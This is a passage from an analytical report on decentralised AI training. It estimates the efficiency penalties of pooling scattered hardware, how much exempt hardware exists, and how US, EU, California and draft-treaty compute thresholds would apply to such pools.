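Practical problems may have counted against scattered hardware. At INTELLECT-2's download speed, a model of this size would take about 48 minutes to reach the nodes, while a training step took 25 minutes. Sending only the changes to the model might have solved this, but Miahi and Belilovsky published their method for doing so later. They also warn that it may work differently with optimisers other than Adam, and INTELLECT-3 used Muon.

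The tasks were also more demanding. In some, the model repaired software over as many as 200 rounds of commands, and Prime Intellect kept over 20,000 prepared software environments for them. The programming tasks alone used more than 4,000 isolated test environments at once. A contributor with a graphics card can't easily provide these environments, but a central service could run the tests while the contributor's card generates the text.

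The simplest explanation is that Prime Intellect had access to a single cluster, which is easier to manage than scattered hardware. This suggests that even supporters of decentralisation will choose a large cluster when they can get one. A group barred by a rule from using large clusters would have more reason to accept the inconvenience of scattered hardware.

### How much work can leave the cluster

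Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share of the compute to grow as models practise on harder problems. Suppose a model makes 16 independent attempts at each problem and succeeds with probability p. The group is useful only if it contains both right and wrong attempts, which happens with probability

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

If the trainer uses only those groups, the compute divides as follows:

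| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Useful groups | Generation compute per unit of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | 0.3 |
| 1% | 15% | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 21 |

Developers can avoid some of this waste by removing hopeless problems in advance, so the last row is an extreme case. But the trend in the table supports the forecast, and scattered nodes do generation well. The nodes may not need to be dedicated to the job. *ROSE* (2026) describes a system that borrows chips from a user-facing service and generates attempts on them while still meeting the service's speed targets.

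A limit on cluster size would still affect the trainer. INTELLECT-3's trainer had 128 H200s, eight times the draft treaty's limit for an exempt cluster. However, the run's other 352 chips could have been in 44 exempt nodes, so an inspector who counted only the large cluster would have seen 27% of the hardware.

Slow links therefore restrict less of a model's development as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Generation took 73% of INTELLECT-3's chips. If half of a model's compute went to reinforcement learning, and generation took the same share of that half, more than a third of the total could run on scattered hardware with little loss.

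A pool can also skip pretraining, where slow links matter most, by starting from an open model, as INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 both did. A rule that counts only the compute a pool adds would leave out all the compute the original developer used. The draft treaty has a separate limit for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning.

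## How much efficiency pooling costs

Scattered machines can generate text for reinforcement learning almost as efficiently as a single cluster, but they are less efficient at training. The number of operations a pool performs therefore overstates how good a model it can produce. A better measure is effective compute, the amount of compute that ordinary training on a single cluster would need to produce an equally good model. If a pool performs 10²⁵ FLOP and a single cluster could have trained an equally good model with 2×10²⁴ FLOP, the pool has a fivefold compute penalty.

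### The separate losses

A simple formula combines the main losses:

effective compute = R × w × d × c × s

R is the number of operations the pool's chips would perform if they never had to wait for one another. The other factors are usually below 1:

- **Waiting (w)** is the share of the time that the chips spend computing.
- **Drift (d)** is how much the model learns per operation when replicas train separately, relative to ordinary training.
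- **Compression (c)** is the share of that learning that survives the errors in shortened messages.
- **Size (s)** is the share that remains when limited memory forces the developer to train a smaller model than the compute would justify.

For example, if w is 0.85, d is 0.5, c is 0.98 and s is 0.9, effective compute is 37% of R, a penalty of 2.7. Multiplying the factors assumes the losses are independent. In practice they interact, and developers often accept more of one loss to reduce another.

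Older chips, electricity and staff affect the price of each operation, so they belong in a second formula:

cost per effective FLOP = (hardware + electricity + staff) ÷ effective compute

If the pool in the example used chips that need three times as much electricity per operation, it would use about eight times as much electricity as a data centre to train an equally good model. Engineers would also have to manage a changing mix of machines, which Epoch AI expects to take a lot of work but not to prevent large runs.

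Training on consumer chips can be inexpensive. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes training a 2-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090 gaming cards for less than $5,090. The run took 1.68×10²² FLOP, or about 3.3×10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. At that price, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $30 million, not counting any efficiency lost to pooling.

### Waiting, compression and memory

Chips wait longer when links are slower or when replicas exchange updates more often. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated large sites that exchange updates every 300 steps. For a 10-billion-parameter model, keeping the chips busy half the time required links of 0.5 gigabits per second, and keeping them busy 95% of the time required 9.1. A typical home upload speed is about an eighth of the 0.5 gigabits. However, the simulated sites finished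 each step in 0.8 seconds. Slower nodes would compute for longer between exchanges, so they would spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

Replicas can also spend less time idle if they exchange updates less often, but training then makes less progress per operation. In tests described in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, going from 100 to 500 inner steps between exchanges raised DiLoCo's utilisation from 36% to 74% in one setting and from 53% to 85% in another. For one of the paper's own DiLoCo variants, the same change raised perplexity from 19.4 to 23.2, a large loss of quality.

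The evidence is mixed on whether long intervals harm larger models less. Charles and colleagues found that they do, at intervals of up to 300 steps. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, intervals of 1,000 steps did little harm to a model with 160 million parameters but noticeable harm to models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. Both results could be right, since 1,000 steps may be too long.

Ordinary clusters also lose time, mainly to hardware failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates training with independent learners and finds that they avoid much of that loss. Splitting a giant data centre's training run among independent learners could therefore save more time than it loses, though a pool of small clusters would gain less.

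Compression barely affects model quality up to a point, then degrades it sharply. In Decoupled DiLoCo's test of a 2-billion-parameter model, sending 4 bits per entry instead of 16 raised the loss by 0.09%, while sending 2 bits raised it by 32%. SparseLoCo tolerates 2 bits because it uses error-feedback buffers.

Memory limits the size of the model. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher's draft treaty exempts, have 1,280 GB of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough for a replica with 80 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a run of 2×10²⁵ FLOP would suit a model of about 400 billion parameters.

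The developer could use the same compute on the 80-billion-parameter model by training it on about 42 trillion tokens, almost three times as many as DeepSeek v3 used. This wouldn't necessarily waste much compute, since developers often train small models on extra text to get good models that are cheap to run. But a single 24 GB card can train only a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, which would need more than 2,000 trillion tokens to use the same compute. More text would stop helping such a small model long before that point.

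Splitting the model across several devices avoids this limit but slows training. According to *Agora*, the pool that trained Pluralis-8B reached 63% of the speed of an equally powerful H100 cluster, not counting any harm from compression.

### The DiLoCo scaling laws

Drift is the hardest loss to estimate because it depends on the number of replicas, and nobody has trained a language model with thousands of them. The most thorough measurements for small numbers of replicas come from Charles and colleagues at Google. They trained models of nine sizes, from 35 million to 10 billion parameters, with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo, whose replicas exchanged updates every 30 steps. At each model size, both methods processed the same number of tokens and so used the same compute.

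Up to 2.4 billion parameters, the team searched for the best learning rate and batch size for each method. For the two largest models, that would have been too expensive, so they used settings predicted from the smaller ones. The table gives the final loss for seven of the nine sizes:

| Parameters | Ordinary training | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Compute penalty with 8 replicas |
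|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35M | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 | 2.2 |
| 180M | 2.950 | 2.943 | 2.957 | 2.981 | 3.019 | 1.6 |
| 550M | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 | 1.4 |
| 1.3B | 2.460 | 2.451 | 2.464 | 2.472 | 2.493 | 1.3 |
| 2.4B | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 | 1.25 |
| 4B | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | – | – |
| 10B | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – | – |

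The last column follows from the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training. With P for the number of parameters, the steps are:

loss ≈ 18.129 × P^(−0.0953)

compute = 6 × P × 20P = 120P²

loss ∝ compute^(−0.0477)

Because the last exponent is so small, making up for a loss that is 1% too high takes about 23% more compute.

With eight replicas, the gap between DiLoCo and ordinary training shrinks steadily as models grow, from 3.9% at 35 million parameters to 1.1% at 2.4 billion. With two replicas, DiLoCo does slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters and above. With four, the gap falls from 2.0% to 0.3% at 2.4 billion parameters, but it is still 0.3% at 10 billion. The gap may have stopped shrinking, or the predicted settings may have been slightly wrong for the largest model.

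DiLoCo with one replica also beats ordinary training at every size, although it saves no communication. The benefit comes from the extra momentum step, which a data centre could also use. Against that stronger baseline, the penalty for eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters is about 1.35 instead of 1.25.

### From eight nodes to ten thousand

Epoch AI concludes from this study that going from one node to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, a penalty of 1.5. If the penalty grows as a power of the number of nodes N, the exponent k follows from that one figure:

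8^k = 1.5, so k = ln 1.5 ÷ ln 8 = 0.195

penalty at 10,000 nodes = 10,000^0.195 ≈ 6

Every doubling of N then raises the penalty by about 14%. Epoch AI calls the sixfold figure naive, and it is best read as a rough guide.

Consider a pool as fast as the volunteer network Folding@home was at its peak, when it performed 2.43×10¹⁸ operations per second. In 100 days, such a pool would perform about 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP. With a sixfold penalty, its effective compute would be

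2.1×10²⁵ ÷ 6 ≈ 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP

This is about a thirtieth of 10²⁶. The figure also assumes the chips are never idle. If they were idle 17% of the time, as INTELLECT-1's were when its nodes were on three continents, effective compute would fall to 2.9×10²⁴.

N in this formula is the number of replicas, which can be much smaller than the number of devices. If 10,000 graphics cards worked in groups of 50, with one replica per group, there would be 200 replicas and the drift penalty would be 2.8. The pool would then also have the losses of pipeline training, which would reduce the total saving.

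The result depends heavily on the starting figure. A penalty of 1.5 at eight replicas fits the study's models of about 335 million parameters. Starting from the 1.25 measured at 2.4 billion parameters gives a penalty of 2.7 at 10,000 replicas, while starting from the 2.2 measured at 35 million parameters gives about 35. Charles and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their results, in which loss rises as the number of replicas to the power 0.0116, and this implies a penalty of almost 9 at 10,000 replicas. They tried several other formulas and did not determine which one is right.

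### Tests with up to 128 replicas

Two papers from 2026 test the extrapolation with many more replicas. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained models of 178 million parameters with up to 128 replicas. At 128, DiLoCo's loss was 16.5% higher than ordinary training's. The loss rose by 0.039 from 4 to 8 replicas, by 0.118 from 32 to 64, and by 0.160 from 64 to 128. If Epoch AI's formula were right, each doubling would have raised the loss by about the same amount.

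Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, trained models of 178 million and 512 million parameters with up to 96 replicas. With 64 replicas and AdamW, DiLoCo's usual inner optimiser, the 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.881. An ordinary run with 178 million parameters reached 2.880 with about an eighth of the compute. The penalty was therefore about 8, while Epoch AI's formula gives 2.25 for 64 replicas.

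They also tested other inner optimisers, which held up much better. The next table converts their results for the 512-million-parameter model into compute penalties, based on how much ordinary training improved between the two model sizes. The AdamW column compares DiLoCo with ordinary AdamW training. The last column compares the best result at each number of replicas with the best ordinary run, which used the SOAP optimiser.

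| Replicas | Epoch AI's formula | DiLoCo with AdamW | Best optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 2.25 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 96 | 2.4 | 16 | 2.4 |

The penalty of 16 is an especially rough estimate, because the loss at 96 replicas was worse than in any of the ordinary runs. The AdamW results also depend on tuning. In another test by Belilovsky and colleagues, adjusting one setting lowered the loss at 64 replicas to 2.849, which corresponds to a penalty of about 6.

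Epoch AI's formula therefore greatly underestimated the penalty for standard DiLoCo at this model size, but it happens to fit the best methods of 2026 quite well. Even with those methods, the penalty rose faster than the formula predicts. If it kept rising at its average rate between 8 and 96 replicas, it would reach about 9 at 10,000 replicas.

The comparison with the best ordinary run matters because better optimisers help data centres too. With 64 replicas and the SPlus optimiser, the loss was 2.646, the same as in ordinary training with AdamW. A data centre that switched from AdamW to SOAP would reach 2.563, so the pooled run was still worse than the best ordinary one.

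### Why many replicas learn less

Belilovsky and colleagues found that most of the penalty does not come from replicas drifting apart between exchanges, which is the usual explanation. They trained the 178-million-parameter model with 64 replicas that averaged their parameters after every step, leaving no time for drift. With AdamW, the loss was 3.157, compared with 3.208 when the replicas went 30 steps between exchanges and 2.880 in ordinary training. More than 80% of the extra loss in the 30-step test therefore appeared without drift, though the one-step and 30-step tests combined the replicas' work in slightly different ways.

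The main cause seems to be the small batch on each replica. These experiments split a fixed total batch among the replicas, so adding replicas made each one's gradient noisier. With AdamW, each replica then scales its steps using its own noisy gradients. Averaging those steps gives a worse result than averaging the gradients first and scaling once.

AdamW also leaves much of the noise concentrated in a few directions where small errors raise the loss a lot. SOAP and SPlus spread the noise more evenly. Better optimisers can reduce this problem, but faster internet connections would not solve it.

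These optimisers need extra memory, which small nodes lack. IsoLoCo, proposed by Horoi and colleagues, might suit them better. It keeps AdamW on each replica and changes only how the replicas' updates are combined, evening out the strength of the different directions in the average. At 128 replicas, it cut the gap to ordinary training from 16.5% to 9.7%. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper reports that its own averaging method worked better than a similar rule, but its system merges part of the model at every step instead of the whole model every 30 steps.

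The batch problem would be severe with 10,000 replicas. If each one processed one 2,048-token sequence per step, the total batch would be 20 million tokens, ten times what Belilovsky and colleagues used for their larger model. Even DeepSeek v3's batch of 63 million tokens would give each replica only three such sequences. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch size grows only as the number of replicas to the power 0.34, so each replica's share would shrink as more were added.

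### Larger models and combined methods

All the tests with more than 16 replicas used models of at most 512 million parameters, and the extra loss from using many replicas is generally smaller for larger models. When Belilovsky and colleagues increased model size from 178 million to 512 million parameters, the extra loss from using 64 replicas fell from 11% to 9% with AdamW and from 3.1% to 1.4% with SPlus. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper reports that training with eight learners matched ordinary training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters.

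Longer training may also reduce the penalty. In the same paper, a 2-billion-parameter model trained by eight learners on 26 billion tokens scored 54.4 on text benchmarks, compared with 55.1 for a model trained the ordinary way. After 1.3 trillion tokens, the scores were 64.9 and 64.5, respectively. A frontier-scale pool would train a much larger model for much longer than any of these experiments did, so its penalty could be well below those measured for small models.

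Combining several methods could raise the penalty again. The penalty from a technique for avoiding waits can grow with the size of the pool, so it may not show up in a small test. *LACCO* (2026) compares ways of letting replicas train while they exchange updates, using a model with 134 million parameters. With two replicas, Eager DiLoCo ended with almost the same loss as ordinary DiLoCo, but with 16 its loss was 3.445, compared with 3.143 for DiLoCo. The paper's own method stayed within 1% of DiLoCo throughout.

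Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1's set-up could train a model eight times as large over the same links if replicas sent only a quarter of the entries, at 4 bits each instead of 8. Such a model would justify about 64 times as much compute. This estimate is about traffic, though, and Epoch AI notes that many of the methods remain untested at scale or in combination. Horoi and colleagues also leave strong compression and pipelines to future work. Covenant-72B combined compression with infrequent exchanges at a large size, but with only about 17 replicas and no matching data-centre run for comparison.

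Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear how far these methods could keep up with ordinary frontier training. Newer measurements only partly answer that question. For a pool with 10,000 replicas and the best current optimisers, a reasonable middle estimate of the penalty for drift is sixfold, though threefold and tenfold are both plausible. With standard DiLoCo and a small model, the penalty could be far higher.

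### Who would accept a sixfold penalty

A sixfold penalty gives a company that can build a large cluster a strong reason not to pool small ones. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 39,000 H100s for 100 days in one data centre. At that penalty, the same run would take about 234,000 H100s for 100 days and use six times as much electricity. A company that needs more than one site would do better to connect a few large ones, where the penalty is small or zero. Epoch AI therefore expects frontier companies to keep building data centres and to leave training over the internet to smaller groups.

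For someone who can't build or rent a large cluster, because of the cost or because a rule forbids it, the alternative to pooling is a single small cluster. The largest they could use without declaring it under Scher's draft treaty has 16 H100s, which could perform about 4×10²² FLOP in 100 days. Ten thousand such clusters would perform 4×10²⁶. After a sixfold penalty, about 7×10²⁵ would remain, roughly 1,700 times as much as one cluster. With a fiftyfold penalty, the pool would still have 200 times the effective compute of one cluster.

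The penalty may matter even less to volunteers, whose graphics cards would otherwise be idle and who each pay only for a little electricity. A group that isn't competing with anyone can also make up for lost efficiency by training for longer. Since the compute used for frontier training grows about fivefold a year, a sixfold penalty puts a pool about 13 months behind a data centre that performs the same number of operations.

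If pooling carries a sixfold efficiency penalty, exempt devices must add up to six times the capacity of a large cluster to do the same training. This gives a regulator some protection, but only while the total exempt capacity is small.

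## How much exempt hardware could be brought together

With a sixfold penalty, a run equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 234,000 H100-equivalents of scattered hardware, or 15,600 clusters of 15 H100s. Nobody knows how much exempt hardware exists. Kryś and colleagues called in 2025 for a precise estimate of what consumer cards and small and medium-sized clusters could supply, but there still doesn't seem to be one. Sales data give a rough idea of the number of consumer cards, but only an upper limit for small clusters.

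### Consumer and workstation cards

Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, puts worldwide shipments of graphics cards for PCs at 44.8 million in 2025 and 11.2 million in the third quarter of 2026. The second quarter's figure was 12.5 million, 10% more than the first quarter's, according to Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*. For 2024, the news site TechPowerUp reports 8.7 million and 9.5 million cards in the first two quarters, and GFreeman, in *JPR*, gives 8.1 million for the third. If the fourth quarter was similar, the total from January 2024 to September 2026 is

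35 + 44.8 + 35.1 ≈ 115 million cards

This leaves out older cards that are still in use and includes newer ones that have already broken. Forecasts of the number in use don't help much because they keep changing. Peddie's firm predicted 119 million for the end of 2028, then 152 million for the end of 2029 in Peddie (2025), *Global add-in board market*, and most recently 193 million for the end of 2030.

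The totals also count a cheap card the same as an RTX 5090. Pluralis required at least 24 GB of graphics memory, and its contributors' cards averaged about 0.3 H100-equivalents. If 2% of the 115 million cards are that good, together they come to

0.02 × 115 million × 0.3 ≈ 700,000 H100-equivalents

The 2% is a guess. At 1% the result is 350,000 H100-equivalents, and at 5% it is 1.7 million. The other 113 million cards are slower and have less memory. If each is worth 0.05 H100-equivalents, which is also a guess, they would add 5.6 million, but a pool that used them would have to split its model into smaller pieces than Pluralis did.

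There is no usable figure for workstations. Peddie (2026), in *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*, counts 72.8 million graphics processors of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes those in workstations but doesn't separate them from those in ordinary PCs, and most are weak graphics units built into other processors. Workstation cards could matter out of proportion to their number, since the best are equivalent to half an H100 and almost a quarter of Pluralis-8B's nodes had one.

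Shipments of new consumer cards are shrinking. Peddie expects them to fall to 33.6 million in 2028 and blames the recent drop partly on AI companies, whose demand for memory has raised card prices. Newer cards are faster, though, so the total computing power in homes could still grow.

### Small clusters and idle data-centre chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips the largest designers have sold, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. In most of its 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. It compares chips by their 8-bit speed, which for most chips gives about the same result as comparing them by 16-bit speed. Epoch AI explains that the Nvidia figures exclude gaming cards, so consumer cards would add to the total.

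By the end of 2025, companies had sold chips worth about 20 million H100-equivalents, around 4 million of them in the last quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Epoch AI finds. If that continued, the total at the end of September 2026 was

20 + 5.0 + 6.3 + 7.9 ≈ 39 million H100-equivalents

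Figures in Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, imply a somewhat higher total. As of July, the roughly 60 sites in Epoch AI's directory had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which would make the world total 44 million. About 40 million is a reasonable working figure.

The 234,000 H100-equivalents needed for the pooled run are 0.6% of that. Small clusters would therefore have enough chips if they hold 3% of the world's AI chips but not if they hold 0.1%, and no public data can show which is closer to the truth. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If their share has not changed, everyone else has about 12 million H100-equivalents. Much of that belongs to other large owners, such as SpaceXAI and specialist cloud companies. Most small clusters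 are probably in the United States, where 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Idle chips in large data centres are another possible source. Epoch AI suggested in December 2025 that a significant fraction of the world's AI compute could be idle for long periods. The market has tightened since then. By May 2026, chip rental prices had risen by about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI-generated text is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. At the end of 2025, perhaps 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not yet running, and these can't be used for training until they are installed.

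A limit on cluster size doesn't exempt idle chips in a large data centre, because the whole cluster is over the limit. They would be exempt only if the rule counted each customer's rented share as a separate cluster.

| Type of hardware | Assumption | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer cards with at least 24 GB | 2% of 115 million cards, at 0.3 each | 700,000 |
| Other recent consumer cards | 113 million cards, at 0.05 each | 5.6 million |
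| Workstation cards | No usable figure | Unknown |
| Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents | 1% of AI chips sold | 400,000 |
| Idle data-centre chips (mostly not exempt) | 1% of AI chips sold | 400,000 |

The two 1% figures only illustrate the scale. Under these assumptions, a pool that recruited either a third of the better consumer cards or almost 60% of the small clusters would have enough hardware for the run.

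### What Folding@home achieved with volunteers

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins fold, is the best evidence of how many people would lend their hardware. It peaked at 2.43×10¹⁸ FLOP/s during the Covid pandemic. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at that speed would total about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4 and Llama 3.

Kryś and colleagues warn against applying the raw count to AI, because training is very different work. Folding@home's tasks were independent, so the computers never had to wait for one another or hold part of a large model. Its 4.8 million ordinary processors would be of little use for training, although they supplied only about 6% of the computing power. Epoch AI's calculation also assumes the peak would last 100 days.

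In another way, the count is too low for today's hardware. Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics cards, so each contributed

0.94 × 2.43×10¹⁸ ÷ 280,000 ≈ 8 trillion operations per second

Newer cards have special circuits for the low-precision arithmetic that AI training uses. At 30% utilisation, an average contributor's card in the Pluralis-8B run would perform about 90 trillion operations per second.

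It is therefore better to take the number of cards from Folding@home and their speed from recent hardware. If 280,000 people lent cards as good as those of Pluralis's contributors, the pool would have 84,000 H100-equivalents. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, it would perform about 2×10²⁶ FLOP, which a sixfold penalty would reduce to 3.6×10²⁵. With ordinary gaming cards at 0.05 H100-equivalents each, the total after the same penalty would be 6×10²⁴ FLOP. Pipeline training would reduce both totals further.

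A volunteer effort as large as Folding@home's would thus fall short of 10²⁶ FLOP even with very good cards. Reaching it would take about 780,000 such cards, almost three times as many as Folding@home had. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for evidence of extraterrestrial life, had over 5 million participants at its peak, according to Gensyn's *GPT@home*, but those participants needed only ordinary computers. AI projects have so far attracted hundreds of people, partly because organisers like Pluralis limited the numbers.

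### What Bitcoin achieved with payments

Bitcoin shows how much equipment a decentralised network can attract when it pays. Miners run machines that compete to add the next block to Bitcoin's ledger, and they earn bitcoins for it. In late 2024, the mining company IREN put the cost of equipment and infrastructure at $30 million for each quintillion guesses (hashes) per second. Epoch AI multiplies this by the speed of the whole network:

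943 × $30 million ≈ $28 billion

Bitcoin machines can't train AI models, so the comparison is only about money. Epoch AI estimates that $30 billion would buy roughly a gigawatt-scale AI data centre, which could complete a training run of 3×10²⁷ FLOP. That looks sound given the cost of Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Epoch AI puts at about $35 billion for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, $30 billion would buy 600,000 H100-equivalents, which would perform 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days with 16-bit numbers, or 3×10²⁷ with 8-bit numbers.

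This is a very optimistic upper limit for exempt hardware. It assumes data-centre prices and no loss from pooling. A sixfold penalty would reduce it to 5×10²⁶. Investors would also have to provide about 200 times as much money as decentralised-training start-ups had raised by mid-2025. People who mine for profit have good reason to build large sites where electricity is cheap. If paid AI pools developed in the same way, much of their hardware would be in clusters too large to be exempt.

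### Growth and the gap to the frontier

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used in decentralised training projects had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, from a tiny base. That is 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up around mid-2031.

Epoch AI doubts that these networks will catch up this decade. Based on Folding@home and Bitcoin, it estimates that the largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. If they also trained for longer, they could use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute per run. Epoch AI says the fast growth could therefore last another three to six years, but that seems too long. At a growth rate of 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years.

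Growth has also slowed since then. The largest decentralised runs in Epoch AI's review used up to 6×10²³ FLOP. If growth had continued at 20-fold a year, the record would have passed 3×10²⁴ FLOP by July 2026, but no run of that size seems to have appeared. Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, used 4.8×10²³ FLOP. Half a year of slow growth is weak evidence of a lasting change, because a single large project could put growth back on trend.

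The gap in hardware is wider still. In late 2025, the largest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, was probably about 3,000 times slower than a frontier data centre. Epoch AI's figures imply a gap of only about 300-fold, with Templar at 9×10¹⁷ FLOP/s and the data centre at 3×10²⁰, but the Templar figure is probably about ten times too high. An average of 17 peers contributed to each round of Covenant-72B, and with eight B200s each they would perform only about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 30% utilisation. Epoch AI's estimate that networks could grow 30-fold to match Folding@home also implies about 8×10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The gap would be smaller if the peers had far more hardware than Covenant AI required.

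Frontier clusters have grown since then. By the same method, Colossus 2, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, can deliver almost 9×10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is about 1,000 times Epoch AI's figure for Templar and almost 9,000 times the lower figure, so Epoch AI's forecast that the networks won't catch up this decade looks even more likely to hold than it did a year ago.

However, a pool could pass a fixed threshold without catching up with the frontier. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B's. If enough people contributed hardware, pools would reach that size in less than two years at 20-fold annual growth, or a little over three years at fivefold.

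### Why people would contribute

Volunteers pay for their own electricity. A computer that draws 500 watts for 100 days uses 1,200 kilowatt-hours, which costs $180 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An enthusiast can afford that, but it is a lot to ask of hundreds of thousands of people. Gensyn, a start-up building a paid network for AI training, argues that such costs limit volunteer projects. Gensyn has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the size of Bitcoin's network, which pays its participants, supports it.

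A paid pool has to offer owners at least as much as they could earn by renting out their chips. For data-centre chips, that is expensive. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour. A developer who rents 39,000 of them in one cluster for 100 days pays

39,000 × 2,400 hours × $2 ≈ $190 million

A pool with a sixfold penalty would have to pay about $1.1 billion for an equally good model. Chip owners may have even better offers. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That is at most $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour.

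Home cards are cheaper because their owners have already bought them for other purposes. At 500 watts and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a card worth 0.3 H100-equivalents costs 7.5 cents an hour to run, or 25 cents per H100-equivalent hour. A sixfold penalty raises this to $1.50. If pipeline training also runs at 63% of a cluster's speed, as Pluralis-8B's did, the cost rises to about $2.40, which exceeds the $2 rental price before the owner earns anything. A smaller penalty or cheaper electricity could make the pool competitive, but the savings would be modest.

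Projects can avoid paying cash by issuing their own cryptocurrency, as Covenant AI's project does through the Bittensor blockchain. Contributors may then accept less than the rental price because they expect the tokens to rise in value. This can pay for a pool for a while, but eventually someone has to want the tokens for another reason, such as access to a valuable model. Gensyn suggests that contributors could own a share of the models they help train. That is harder if the project publishes the model, because anyone can then use it without paying.

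A rule against large clusters would change these incentives. Developers who could no longer legally rent a large cluster would be willing to pay more for scattered hardware. If the rule also reduced demand for small clusters, for example because companies cut AI research, the clusters' owners would accept lower prices. Today's low participation is therefore a poor guide to how much hardware a pool could attract under a strict treaty.

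## Thresholds for clusters and for training runs

Whether scattered hardware is exempt depends on what a rule measures. A 2023 US executive order counted the machines in a single data centre. The European Union and California count the operations in a training run. The draft treaty by Scher and others limits both.

### The US cluster definition of 2023

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to tell the government where it was and how much computing power it had. The order left the technical definition to the Secretary of Commerce but supplied one for the meantime. In the text published by the Federal Register (2023), a cluster had to meet three conditions:

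1. It had "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter".
2. The machines were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". Two machines are transitively connected if a chain of such links runs between them, even if no cable joins them directly.
3. It had "a theoretical maximum computing capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second".

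10²⁰ operations per second is the peak rate of about 101,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers, or half as many using 8-bit numbers. The order didn't specify a number format. At 30% utilisation, 101,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 39 days.

A cluster counted only if it met all three conditions, so a company with 50,000 H100s in each of ten cities would have had nothing to report, even if all 500,000 chips were training the same model. The definition also excluded pools of any size that work over the internet, unless a member had a reportable cluster of its own.

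The order also required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences, wherever the chips were located. The company with chips in ten cities would therefore have had to report a training run of that size, but not the chips themselves.

But the order brought back the location test in its rules for cloud companies. It called for regulations requiring US providers to report foreign customers who trained models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the Secretary of Commerce decided otherwise, a model counted only if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and its developer trained it on a cluster that met the three conditions. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a summary from the law firm Fenwick, Harned warned that advances in distributed training might let developers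 train frontier models without triggering such requirements.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a different definition, which dropped the single-data-centre condition and raised the minimum link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second (Federal Register, 2024). Two distant sites could then count as one cluster, but only if the links between them met that minimum. Google's training run across four US regions used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, so the regions would still have counted as separate clusters.

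The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms, exceeded the thresholds. But its definition of a company included "any other organized group of persons", such as a research centre, so an organised volunteer project in the United States might have had to report a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations.

None of these thresholds is in force. The White House (2025) told Congress that a new executive order had revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, used the original figures for link speed and capacity but did not require the machines to be in a single data centre, according to Harned. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

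### Counting the operations in a run

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP are presumed to pose a systemic risk, and their providers have extra duties. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

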